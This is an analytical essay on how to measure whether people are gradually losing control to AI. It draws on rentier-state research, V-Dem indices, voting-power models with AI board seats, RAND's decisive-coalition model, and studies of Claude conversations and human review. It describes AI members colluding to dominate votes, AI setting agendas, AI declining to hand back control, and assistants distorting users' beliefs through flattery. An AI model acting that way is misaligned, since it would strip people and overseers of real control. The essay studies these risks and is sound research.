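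Laura Paler's *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013) describes an experiment with about 1,900 people in Blora, a district in Java, Indonesia. She led some of them to think of the district's budget as money raised from their own taxes, and others to think of it as a windfall. The tax group was more willing to monitor the budget and to act against the incumbent government. The framing mattered much less when people also received information about how the district spent its money. If that holds elsewhere, openness about spending could replace some of the vigilance that taxation produces.

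Both experiments concern what people do when a government taxes them, but the claim about dependence is mainly about what governments do when they need people. Neither experiment tested whether officials gave the more active citizens anything they wanted, and both were far too short to affect institutions.

### The intelligence curse

In 2025 Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine applied the oil argument to AI in a series of essays called *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that once AI can do most work, governments and companies will get their income from AI and lose their reason to invest in people, much as oil states have little reason to invest in workers. They expect firms to automate entry-level jobs first, then more senior ones. Their remedies include building AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, spreading it widely, and strengthening democratic institutions before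 the need for people disappears.

Kulveit and colleagues make the same comparison with oil states and also consider the police and the army. A government that harms its security forces, or the people they come from, too badly risks a coup. Individual officers can also refuse orders. Automated forces would weaken both checks, as well as the threat of revolt that Acemoglu and Robinson emphasise.

The usual reply is that institutions and habits can survive the conditions that produced them. Norway's fuel exports were 13 percent of national income in 1995, a larger share than Iran's in the 1980s, yet Norway remained one of the world's most democratic countries. It had given all adults the vote by 1913, more than half a century before it found oil. Norway also fits a broader pattern. Andersen and Ross cite other studies in which oil keeps dictatorships in power but has no average effect on democracies.

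This is a strong reply to the claim that oil money destroys democracy. It is weaker as a forecast about AI, because Norway's government has always needed its people, and no democracy has yet existed without needing most of its people for anything. Most Norwegian adults work and pay tax, and the government saves much of its oil income in a fund that pays for between a fifth and a quarter of its budget. Some democracies with oil have also failed. Venezuela was a democracy in 1995, when fuel exports were 19 percent of national income, and has since become authoritarian, though oil was only one of several causes.

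Another weakness of the comparison with oil is that governments in oil states usually own the oil, whereas private companies own most of the leading AI systems. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil, and Andersen and Ross found no clear harm to democracy in those years. If AI profits go to companies that governments have to tax, governments may come to depend on those companies. Ordinary people could lose their bargaining power either way, but in this case the owners of AI would gain it.

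### Which kinds of dependence could be tracked?

The best-supported indicator is the share of government revenue that comes from people's work. In the United States, individual income and payroll taxes made up over four-fifths of federal revenue in 2024, although some of that was tax on investment income. Evidence from oil states suggests that a large fall in this share would be a warning, at least in countries that are not already secure democracies.

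Nationalisations of oil could have given several years' warning: they peaked between 1973 and 1976, and the gap in democracy between countries with and without oil opened around 1980. The gap opened because other countries democratised faster, not because oil states became less democratic on average, so tracking only the oil states would not have revealed it.

To measure how much a government depends on people's work, researchers would have to count only taxes on wages and on what people buy with their wages. Suppose a government collects 100 from AI companies and pays 60 of it to people without jobs, who pay 15 back in sales tax. Those people seem to provide 13 percent of its revenue (15 ÷ 115), but the government would have 45 more without them. The labour share would be a useful check, though it has the faults described earlier.

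Another possible indicator is the number of people a country needs for a given amount of military force. There is fairly strong evidence that mass armies led to taxes on the rich, but mixed evidence that they led to the vote. Military force has no agreed unit, and spending is a poor substitute. If soldiers' pay doubled, the number of soldiers per dollar would fall even though the army needed just as many. Head counts can also mislead. Sweden's army in 1632 equalled 19 percent of its population, the highest figure in Onorato and colleagues' data, because it included large numbers of foreigners. The decline since 1970 also means the baseline was already falling before AI could have affected it.

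The number of people a government would need to suppress a revolt may matter more than either, and it is the hardest to measure. The *Online Appendix for Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* counts only troops meant for use against foreign enemies, so it leaves out the police. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) that nonviolent campaigns were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces changed sides. Some may have changed sides because the government was already losing. Police head counts are available for many countries, but they don't show how many officers could refuse an order before the government had to give way.

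## Can control be captured in a single score?

The slope of policy on opinion, an agency's discretion and the labour share are measured in different units, so nobody can combine them into one score or use them to say which of two countries has lost more control. Social scientists have tried to produce a single comparable number by asking experts to rate each country, and by calculating from a body's voting rule how often each member's vote would decide the result.

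### How V-Dem scores a country

The largest expert-rating project is Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. Its data cover 202 countries and territories, some of them back to 1789. Five or more experts on a country typically answer each question independently. For example, they rate how free and fair an election was from 0, for a fundamentally flawed election, to 4, for one whose faults were largely unintentional and made little difference.

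Two experts may score the same situation differently, one giving it a 3 and the other a 2. V-Dem's *Methodology* treats each score as an imperfect sign of a level that nobody can observe, much as Selin did with the independence of agencies. A statistical model estimates how reliable and how strict each expert is. To compare strictness across countries, V-Dem has some experts rate several countries and also asks experts to rate the same imaginary cases.

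V-Dem then combines the answers into indices that run from 0 to 1. Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *Methodology*, give the formula for electoral democracy:

electoral democracy = ½ × (product of five components) + ½ × (weighted average of the same five)

The components are clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression, each weighted a quarter in the average, and suffrage and elected officials, each weighted an eighth. The product reflects the idea that every component is necessary, since a vote gives people little control if officials falsify the count. The average lets strength in one component make up for weakness in another.

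A country that scores 0.9 on all five components has a product of 0.59 and an average of 0.9, so its index, the mean of the two, is about 0.745. A country with perfect scores on four components and 0.59 on freedom of expression gets nearly the same index, although its entire shortfall is in that one component.

The index of liberal democracy, which V-Dem uses for most of its headline figures, adds a component L for civil liberties, the rule of law, and checks on the executive by courts and parliament. If E is electoral democracy, the formula is:

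liberal democracy = 0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × E^1.585 × L

V-Dem chose the exponent so that a country with an E of 0.5 and a perfect L would score 0.5.

In 2025 the American score for electoral democracy fell from 0.84 to 0.74, and the score for liberal democracy fell from 0.75 to 0.57, the largest one-year drop in the country's record. Under the formula, these figures imply that L fell from about 0.89 to 0.74, and that the declines in E and L each account for roughly half of the drop in the liberal democracy score. The fall in E came mainly from lower scores for freedom of expression and the media. Elections contributed little, because experts answer most questions about them only in election years, so the 2025 score reuses their answers about 2024.

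V-Dem puts the American score for 2025 between 0.51 and 0.62, with a 68 percent chance that the true value lies in that range. The 2024 score is well above it, so random disagreement among experts is unlikely to explain the drop.

### Has the world become less democratic?

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 74 percent of the world's people lived in autocracies in 2025, up from 50 percent in 2005. It counts 44 countries becoming less democratic and 18 becoming more democratic. How far the world's average level of democracy has fallen depends on the weight given to each country.

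| Weighting | Peak of liberal democracy | Score in 2025 | Last time it was this low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every country equally | 0.41 (2012) | about 0.37 | 1995 |
| By population | 0.39 (2003) | about 0.27 | 1978 |
| By size of economy | 0.60 (2000) | about 0.38 | more than 50 years ago |

The population figures depend heavily on a few large countries. V-Dem classed India as a democracy in 2005 and now classes it as an autocracy. India has nearly 18 percent of the world's people, so this change accounts for most of the rise from 50 to 74 percent. The project's steering committee, describing the same data, stresses that most countries were about as democratic in 2025 as in 2015.

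*Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2024) asked whether the experts had simply become gloomier. It looked for the decline in facts that require little judgment, such as whether the governing party lost an election. Governing parties have lost at about the same rate since 2000, and winners' shares of votes and seats have, if anything, shrunk. Leaders reached a term limit 234 times between 2000 and 2018. They tried to get around it 60 times and succeeded 34 times, with no clear trend. Governments jailed more journalists, but fewer journalists were murdered after about 2008. An average of 12 objective indicators, excluding the figures on journalists, was near its all-time high in 2020.

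Little and Meng suggest that heavy news coverage of threats to democracy may have made experts harsher. In that case:

change in score = real change + change in the experts' shared bias

V-Dem's model can correct for one expert who is stricter than the others, but it assumes that each expert's strictness stays the same over time. If all of a country's experts became stricter in the same year, the model would record the change as a real decline. A small shift in strictness would be enough to produce a fall as large as the one in the equally weighted average since 2012, which is about 0.04 on a scale of 0 to 1.

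Knutsen, Marquardt and eight other V-Dem researchers replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that a shared bias should lower scores almost everywhere. But between 2012 and 2022, electoral democracy fell clearly in 32 countries, rose clearly in 11 and did not change significantly in more than 100. They also checked whether experts had lowered their old ratings, as they might if they decided they had been too generous. Fewer than 1.4 percent had changed any, and those who did were not consistently harsher.

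The uneven pattern is the better of these two arguments, though experts' gloom could also be uneven if it affected those rating countries in the news more. The lack of revisions is less convincing, because an expert can rate this year more strictly without revising their rating for 2010.

Knutsen and colleagues also criticise the objective index. Many of its indicators are so easy to satisfy that a government can do a lot of damage before its score falls. One gives top marks for holding multiparty elections, which a badly flawed democracy can easily do. Term limits count in a country's favour, but Turkey adopted them while its president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, was centralising power. The index also lacks data on at least a quarter of the indicators for 43 percent of its yearly country scores. Even the objective facts involve some judgment. In one of the election datasets that Little and Meng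 used, two people coding the same election agreed 83 percent of the time on average.

V-Dem researchers later tested the bias in an experiment with 334 V-Dem experts (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues 2025, *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*). Of these experts, 88 percent thought that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. To bring this to mind, the researchers asked roughly half of them about the world before their own country. On a scale from 0 for substantial decline to 1 for substantial improvement, this group rated their own country's trend 0.31 and the others rated it 0.35, a difference that was not statistically significant. Being asked about the world first did significantly lower the experts' rating of the trend in local restaurants, which was 0.63, compared with 0.71 in the other group.

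Marquardt and colleagues take this as a sign that experts can keep general pessimism out of their judgments about their own subject, but the experiment is too small to establish that. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect on democracy runs from −0.11 to 0.02, so the effect could be as large as the one on restaurants. Changing the order of two questions is also a very mild treatment compared with reading a decade of headlines. More reassuringly, they also found that experts' actual ratings of democracy in their country followed their view of that country's trend more closely than their view of the world's.

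The two sides partly agree. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng note that none of their critics disputes the finding that electoral competition has held steady. Little and Meng, in turn, accept that experts may be detecting something the objective facts miss. But they still ask why leaders who have supposedly weakened the checks on their power aren't staying in office longer. Voters may punish leaders who try to weaken those checks. Or the damage may take longer to affect elections than Little and Meng's data can show, since most of the data stop in 2020.

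Shared pessimism is unlikely to explain the American drop in 2025, because scores in the vast majority of countries hardly moved that year. But it could explain a drift of 0.04 over 13 years. This makes it harder to use the scores to detect gradual disempowerment, which would presumably look more like the drift.

V-Dem's past scores can also change between releases, because it recruits new experts every year, lets existing ones revise old ratings and recalculates the whole series. V-Dem's *Download the data* (2026) therefore warns users not to compare scores from different releases. A researcher who compared a score published today with one published in 2036 could mistake a revision for a real change.

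### What the ratings leave out

Coppedge and colleagues list seven principles that people associate with democracy. The closest to control is the majoritarian principle, that a majority should be able to turn its will into policy. V-Dem has not found a defensible way to measure this principle fully. Instead, it publishes an index of whether different parties control different branches of government, which describes institutions but doesn't measure whether policy would change if people wanted something else.

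The liberal democracy index mostly covers who holds office, how they got there, and who can criticise or overrule them. It does not cover who drafts bills, writes ministers' briefings, or decides which problems reach ministers. If AI systems did all of this, a country with clean elections, a free press and independent courts could still score very highly.

Administration is partly covered, because experts rate whether officials are impartial and follow the rules. But software that applied a harsh rule without exceptions might improve that rating.

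AI may also help produce the ratings. Experts currently give a score without recording the facts behind it. The political scientist Seraphine Maerz has proposed that language models prepare referenced background information and provisional scores for each country and question, which the experts would check. That would make ratings easier to verify, but it would also give all of a country's experts the same starting point, and any slant in it would be the kind of shared error that V-Dem's model can't correct.

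### How often does one vote decide?

We don't need experts' judgment when a body has a known voting rule. The usual measure is a member's Banzhaf power, the share of the other members' possible voting patterns in which that member's vote decides the result. It is named after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who published it in 1965, although the British scientist Lionel Penrose had proposed much the same measure in 1946.

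Power in this sense can be very different from a member's share of the votes. In the 1960s the six supervisors of Nassau County, New York, had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a motion needed 58 to pass. Any two of the three largest could pass a motion, but one of them joined by all the smaller supervisors had at most 56 votes, which was too few. The supervisor with 21 votes therefore had no power, despite holding 18 percent of the total.

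On a five-seat board with majority rule, each member's four colleagues can vote yes or no in 16 patterns. A member's vote decides the result only when the colleagues split two against two, which happens in 6 of the 16, so each member has a power of 0.375.

This is Dahl's measure of power applied to a vote. The motion passes in 11 of the 16 patterns if a member votes yes and in 5 if she votes no. The difference, 11/16 − 5/16, is 0.375.

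We can also list the decisive coalitions, which are the groups that can settle a decision if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. On this board, the minimal coalitions are the 10 possible groups of three. The table shows what happens to them as AI systems take over seats.

| AI seats | Coalitions of humans only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AI only |
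|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI seats, every winning coalition still needs at least one human. With three, the AI members can decide any question on their own, and the humans need at least one AI vote to decide anything. Yet each remaining human's Banzhaf power stays at 0.375, because the measure does not depend on who the other members are.

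That result also assumes that everyone votes independently, as if by tossing a coin. AI members might not vote independently, particularly if they were copies of one model and read the same documents.

| How the AI members vote | Power of each human | Power of the AI members |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three, independently | 0.375 | 0.375 each |
| Two, always together | 0.25 | 0.75 as a pair |
| Three, always together | 0 | 1 as a group |

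A pair that always votes together decides the result unless the three humans are unanimous, which happens in 2 of their 8 voting patterns. Each human's vote can change the result only when the other two humans both vote against the pair.

AI members don't have to agree on everything to have nearly this effect. If three of them voted together on 90 percent of questions and split two to one on the rest, each human's vote would decide the result only 5 percent of the time. The humans might still like most of what the board did if the AI members usually wanted the same things as they did, but in Barry's terms that would be luck, with very little decisiveness.

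Human directors vote together too, and the coin-toss assumption is unrealistic for any real body, especially a large one. If a million voters tossed coins, about 95 percent of elections would finish with each side between 49.9 and 50.1 percent, and one vote would break a tie about once in 1,250 elections. Andrew Gelman and two colleagues made this criticism in 2004, using results from real elections, which are rarely that close. Banzhaf power is best understood as a description of the voting rule, not a forecast of how often someone's vote will decide the outcome.

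### The RAND model

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) apply the idea of decisive coalitions to the loss of control to AI. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are human. They hope to use these metrics for any collective decision, from a company board's to a parliament's.

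An organisation that uses AI could reduce people's control by removing humans from a decision, giving AI systems a say in it, or letting AI choose which options people get to consider.

The five-seat board shows why measuring control requires more than one metric. Suppose the company abolishes two human seats and gives that work to software. A majority now takes two votes instead of three, and the number of minimal winning coalitions falls from 10 to three. Each remaining director's power rises from 0.375 to 0.5, because two colleagues split evenly more often than four do. Anyone who tracked only the average power of the humans still on the board would record an improvement. Tracking coalition size as well would show that two people can now settle a decision that used to require three.

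Control over the agenda is harder to detect. If an AI system draws up the shortlist and five humans vote on it, the official record shows only human votes and looks no different. The excluded options never come up, much like issues left off a pollster's questionnaire. The system can be included in the measure as a sixth voter with a veto, so that each option needs its approval as well as three human votes. Its power is then 0.5, and each human's falls by half, from 0.375 to 0.1875. This assumes that the system accepts and rejects options at random. A system that favoured particular options could have more influence, for example by pairing its preferred option with one the humans were sure to reject.

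In the end state of the model, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. No choice can then be made without all of its members, and nobody outside it can affect the outcome. Moon and Boudreaux suggest monitoring how far an institution is from this state.

The number of minimal coalitions can mislead if we don't also look at who is in them. A five-person board that required unanimity would have only one, consisting of everybody, and each member could block any proposal. A five-member board that decides by majority formally has 10, even if three of its members are AIs that always vote together. If we count those three as a single voter, it has only one, so whoever does the counting has to decide which members vote independently.

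A single coalition doesn't make the loss of control irreversible either. Shareholders could dismiss three AI directors at the next annual meeting. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives other reasons why people might not recover control: the AI systems would have to agree to give it back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many organisations would be expensive and complicated. These reasons are plausible, but they depend on facts about skills, costs and law that a list of coalitions doesn't include.

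Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, and suggest that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes decisions, such as military ones. On the five-seat board, a limit of two AI seats would guarantee at least one human in every decisive coalition. But if the two AI members always voted together, they would need only one of the three humans to win a vote. The board would meet the requirement even though the pair had three times the power of any one human.

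### Having options and knowing how to use them

A measure called empowerment needs no votes at all. The computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed it in 2005 for robots and other agents. It is the most information that an agent's actions can carry into what the agent later observes:

empowerment = the maximum of I(actions; later observations) over all ways of choosing actions

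Here I is mutual information, which measures, in bits, how much we learn about the later observation from knowing the action. A person who can pull one of eight levers has 3 bits of empowerment if each lever reliably produces a different result, since 2³ is 8, and none if they all do the same thing.

The measure doesn't require anyone to know what the person wants, so it could apply to a shopper or a citizen as well as a board member. Some AI researchers have suggested building assistants that try to increase the person's score.

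But a person can have many options without knowing how to use them. Suppose the eight levers have no labels. The person still has 3 bits of empowerment, because the calculation concerns what someone who knew the levers could achieve, but her first pull has only a one-in-eight chance of producing the result she wants. Similarly, an AI system could raise a minister's formal empowerment by giving her hundreds of policies to choose from, each with a definite effect, yet leave her less able to get what she wants than when she had three policies she understood.

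The measure also doesn't capture the direction of influence. A switch that always does the opposite of its label gives its user 1 bit, the same as a switch that works properly. Dahl would have called the reversed switch negative power, and it is useful only to someone who knows it is reversed.

Even the size of a loss of control depends on the measure used. On the five-seat board, if everyone votes independently, each vote carries about 0.10 bits of information about the outcome. If two AI members always vote together, a human's vote carries about 0.05 bits. The human loses more than half of her influence by this measure, but only a third of her Banzhaf power.

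### When nobody knows the voting rule

The main objection to calculating power from coalitions is that few real decisions have a known voting rule. A decision to refuse someone a benefit may depend on a caseworker, a manager, a software designer and a tribunal, and no document sets out how much each counts. Prices and social norms have no list of voters.

Written rules can also miss people or systems that influence decisions. For example, a board's voting rules may cover its three human directors but leave out two AI systems that advise the board without voting and always agree with each other.

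| How the directors treat the advice | Power of each director |
|---|---|
| They ignore it | 0.5 |
| They count each system's advice as a vote | 0.25 |
| They always follow it | 0 |

The written rule is the same in all three cases, so a researcher who relied on it would report a power of 0.5 for directors who might have none.

Researchers could try to work out the real rule from past decisions, but too many rules are possible. For five voters, there are 7,579 rules under which an extra yes vote never defeats a motion, excluding those that pass everything or nothing. For six voters, there are nearly 8 million. Five people can vote in 32 different patterns, but a board that is almost always unanimous rarely produces more than two of them, so its record fits a huge number of rules. As with Dahl's chameleon, a director who agrees with the AI on every question might be following it, or the AI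 might have learned to recommend what she already wants.

The objection is much weaker for bodies that have a written rule and follow it, such as courts, juries and shareholder meetings. At Anthropic, the founders' controlling share has a Banzhaf power of 1 on most matters, and all the other shares together have none. Researchers could also easily list the human and AI members of such bodies every year, though they would still have to find out who advises the members and who sets the agenda.

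For decisions without a clear rule, Boudreaux suggests observing how often people override an AI's recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and whether a system handles one task or many. Researchers can observe all three without knowing who is formally decisive. But the three have different units, so they can't be added into a single score.

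## What do current measures of AI's role show about human control?

Kulveit and colleagues followed their forecast with a list of things to measure. For the economy, they proposed tracking AI's share of national income, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much money AI spends without supervision. For politics, they suggested tracking the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand the law. Most of these quantities have no published figures. Only the complexity of legislation has a long record, and it was rising well before AI could have affected it.

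| Proposed measure | Published figures | Record from before AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of national income | None known, only substitutes such as AI companies' sales | Zero by definition |
| Share of major corporate decisions that AI makes | None known | Close to zero |
| Money AI spends without supervision | None known | Large, if automated trading counts |
| Complexity of legislation | Several academic measures | Yes, for decades |

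National accounts divide income between labour and capital, and Kulveit and colleagues want AI to have its own category. This is hard because AI's contribution depends on how it is measured. Suppose a firm pays 20 a year to people who answer customers' letters, then replaces them with an AI service that costs 5 a year. AI's contribution is 5 if we count what the firm pays for the service and 20 if we count the work it took over. If competition then cuts the price to 1, AI's contribution falls from 5 to 1 by the first method, even though the service does the same work.

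Companies don't publish records of who or what shaped each major decision. Even with such records, a researcher would have to judge whether JPMorgan's portfolio managers or their AI system had decided how to vote. Payments leave better records, but these rarely show whether a person approved each payment. Machines were also spending money unsupervised before today's AI, for example in automated share trading.

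Legal complexity does have a historical baseline. *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law* (Katz et al., 2020) measured federal legislation in the United States and Germany from 1994 to 2018 and found that it had grown longer and more interconnected in both countries. Because this growth was already under way, a further rise would be weak evidence about AI. It would also be hard to interpret, because Huber and Shipan treated longer laws as a sign that legislators were leaving less discretion to officials.

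Any measure of AI's share of an activity is zero for the years before AI existed. Those zeros provide a starting point but not a baseline, because they contain no normal variation and don't show how much control people had then.

### Dashboards and usage figures

The website *Tracking AI Influence* collects indicators of AI's influence over the economy, culture and social life, alongside news about gradual disempowerment. AI's influence can grow without an equal loss of people's influence. For example, a driver may follow a navigation app's directions at most turns, but she still chooses where to go and can ignore the directions.

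Some of the most detailed usage figures come from Anthropic, whose Economic Index classifies samples of conversations with its Claude models. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) rated how much people left to Claude's judgment in each conversation, from 1 for none to 5 for extreme. Conversations in Claude Code, a tool that carries out long programming tasks, scored 0.37 points higher on average than those in the company's chat and office products. About two-thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more when doing the same kinds of task. For a blog post or article, the median chat had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt.

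The rating can't distinguish someone who sent a single prompt and accepted whatever came back from someone who explained what they wanted in a single prompt and got it. The second person would have a high degree of control with very little effort.

The Index also doesn't yet track change over time well. The share of conversations in which people handed over a complete task rose from 27 to 39 percent during 2025, but the trend seems to have reversed slightly between November 2025 and February 2026, when Anthropic found a small increase in collaborative use. The overall figure also depends on which products people use. In an earlier edition, Anthropic classed 77 percent of businesses' automated access to Claude as automation, compared with about 50 percent of use on its website. If all use began on the website and half of it moved to the business route, the combined figure would rise from 50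 to 63.5 percent even if the rate on each route stayed the same. Anthropic added ratings of AI autonomy in January 2026, and they go back only to November 2025. The June edition also changed how the company samples conversations.

Outsiders can do little to check or extend these figures, because the data belong to a few companies. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies, but the company still collected the data for them.

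### Using AI is not losing control

The main criticism of these measures, made in the forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, is that many proposals don't separate uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. If everybody used AI to write all their code, they might simply be getting more done. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly argues that delegation doesn't reduce human control as long as people can still decide, replace the system and revise the arrangement.

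Anthropic's categories partly capture this distinction. The company defines autonomy as how far users delegate decisions to Claude. Slator's *New Anthropic Economic Index Translation Data 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses translation to show how autonomy differs from automation. A person may hand over an entire translation but few decisions, because the original text largely determines the result.

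Google's software development shows that people can use AI for most of a task without giving up a matching amount of control. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Tracking only authorship or only human involvement would give a misleading picture of how much of the work people had handed over to AI.

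The 88 percent may overstate control, since "steer" could mean anything from designing a system to typing one sentence. It also needs a baseline. Rachel Potvin and Josh Levenberg reported in *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* (2016) that on a typical workday Google's developers made about 16,000 changes to its code and automated systems made another 24,000. By that count, people made only 40 percent of the changes a decade earlier, and few would say Google had lost control of its software. The two percentages probably define a change differently, but they show that the right baseline for human involvement isn't necessarily 100 percent.

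The forum post suggests several better signs of disempowerment. One is that people can no longer predict what a system will do. An artist who can produce the picture she has in mind has more control over it than someone who picks the best of 20 generated images. The post also proposes interviewing people about how they use AI, and counting them as less empowered if they say they are. But self-reports can miss a loss of control that people don't notice or don't mind. In Anthropic's June survey of about 9,700 users, who were not representative of the public, those who delegated most were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. Their optimism may be justified, but it doesn't show how much they still decide for themselves.

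### When AI distorts what people believe and want

The slope of policy on opinion can't reveal a loss of control over how people form their opinions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Claude, comes closer to measuring this. It defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically theirs, or their actions don't fit their values.

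They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince him that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might pressure him into ranking economic needs above a forest he values. Or he might know what he thinks but, being short of time, ask the assistant to draft a public comment and submit one that misrepresents him. In all three cases, an official who faithfully followed public comments would not be doing what the person wanted.

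The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out those with little relevance, such as purely technical requests, and a stronger one rated the rest from none to severe. People's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the ratings mostly concern the potential for distortion. For example, an assistant that confirms a delusion creates a severe potential for distortion, whether or not the user believes it.

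Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgments or actions was rarer. Moderate or severe potential for any of these distortions appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 percent of those about society and culture or about health, and under 1 percent of those about software. The assistant endorsed users' existing beliefs or claimed false precision more often than it invented facts.

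Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user who regretted sending a message the AI had written. In 0.048 percent of conversations they found distorted beliefs that people had acted on, and in 0.018 percent they found distorted actions. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

The rates are less certain than their narrow confidence intervals suggest. The model rated about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations as having severe potential for distorted beliefs. If it wrongly gave that rating to one harmless conversation in 2,000, about 750 of the 1,140 would be mistakes. More than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of those given by human raters. But the scale has only four levels, so a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every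 human rating except "severe".

Privacy rules also limited the researchers to single conversations, so the 1,140 could come from 1,140 people who had one each or from 114 people who had ten each. The difference matters a lot for control because the damage may build up in people who keep returning.

Among the conversations in the study that users had chosen to rate, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. New models appeared at about that time, but the kinds of people who gave ratings may also have changed. Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average, which is another reason to distrust self-reports, at least those given immediately afterwards.

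Nobody has a comparable record from before AI. People have always taken bad advice from friends, preachers and fortune tellers, but we don't know how often those conversations would have been rated severe. The study can therefore show that a kind of harm exists and where it is most common, but not whether people's beliefs and values are less their own than they used to be.

### How much people review

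Another measure is the share of AI's work that a person checks. A pilot that began in Utah in October 2026 allows an AI system from Nolla Health to prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

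If the physician reviews every decision in both of the early stages, the review rate stays at 100 percent until the 500th patient. But the physician's control drops after the 100th, because a bad prescription can then reach a patient before anyone has reviewed it. A review rate therefore means little unless we also know whether the reviewer can stop a decision before it takes effect.

The move to sampling reduces control over individual cases more than control over the system. Suppose the AI writes 300 prescriptions a week, 3 of them are wrong, and the physician checks 30 at random. On average, the check misses nine in ten of the wrong prescriptions. But the sample has a 27 percent chance of including at least one of them in any given week, and a 72 percent chance over four weeks, so the physician would probably find a persistent fault within a month or two.

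Reducing review may also be sensible. Hospitals supervise junior doctors less as they gain experience, and the early stages provide some evidence for doing the same with the AI. If the physician found no errors in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 percent. After 500 cases without an error, the upper limit would be about 0.6 percent. Both figures assume the physician would have recognised an error. Supervision of junior doctors is also the natural pre-AI comparison, although nobody seems to have compiled a long record of how often their supervisors overruled them.

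In many jobs, time limits how much people can review. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents working interactively at the company were logging six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would take half the working week. A non-technical employee who works 40 hours a week and has 5 for reading could read at most a quarter of it, or an eighth if the agents' output doubled. This measure is useful because it gives an upper limit on review without anyone having to judge how careful the review is. It doesn't measure control directly, since managers have never read everything their staff write.

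The quality of human review can also fall as the amount of it increases. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of more than 20 companies whose workers were spending more of their time supervising automated systems. It also describes a paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, who argue that people may pay less attention when an AI agent keeps asking for approval, and that long reliance on automation may erode the skills they need to supervise it.

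### Planting errors for reviewers to find

The forum post suggests testing whether reviewers are rubber-stamping AI's decisions by sending them cases they should reject. This seeded-error test solves a problem with counting how often people overrule AI. In the example below, reviewers in both offices overrule 5 percent of an AI system's decisions and never reject a good one.

| | AI's mistakes per 1,000 cases | Mistakes the reviewers catch | Planted mistakes they catch, out of 100 |
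|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewers | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Inattentive reviewers | 200 | 50 | 25 |

The rate of overruling is identical, but the planted mistakes reveal the difference. They also allow an estimate of how many real mistakes there were:

real mistakes = real mistakes caught ÷ share of planted mistakes caught

For the inattentive reviewers, that is 50 ÷ 0.25, or 200. The programmer Harlan Mills proposed this method in the early 1970s to estimate how many bugs remained in a program. It assumes that planted mistakes are as easy to find as real ones. If the planted ones are easier to find, the estimate will be too low.

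A catch rate needs to be compared with how often the reviewer rejects good cases, because someone who rejected a quarter of all cases at random would also catch about 25 of the 100 planted mistakes. Subtracting the share of good cases rejected from the share of bad cases rejected gives a measure much like Dahl's, and the random reviewer would score zero on it. This difference shows by experiment whether the decision would have been different if the AI's output had been unacceptable.

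Seeded errors are also the only one of these closer measures of control with a substantial record from before today's AI. The US Congress's auditor, then called the General Accounting Office, reported in *Aviation Security* (2000) that airport screeners missed 13 percent of the dangerous objects that undercover agents carried through checkpoints in 1978 and 20 percent in 1987. In 2015 ABC News reported that testers had got mock weapons or explosives past American screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, or 96 percent. Much of the increase may come from changes in the tests, because the auditors found that performance fell sharply as tests became more realistic.

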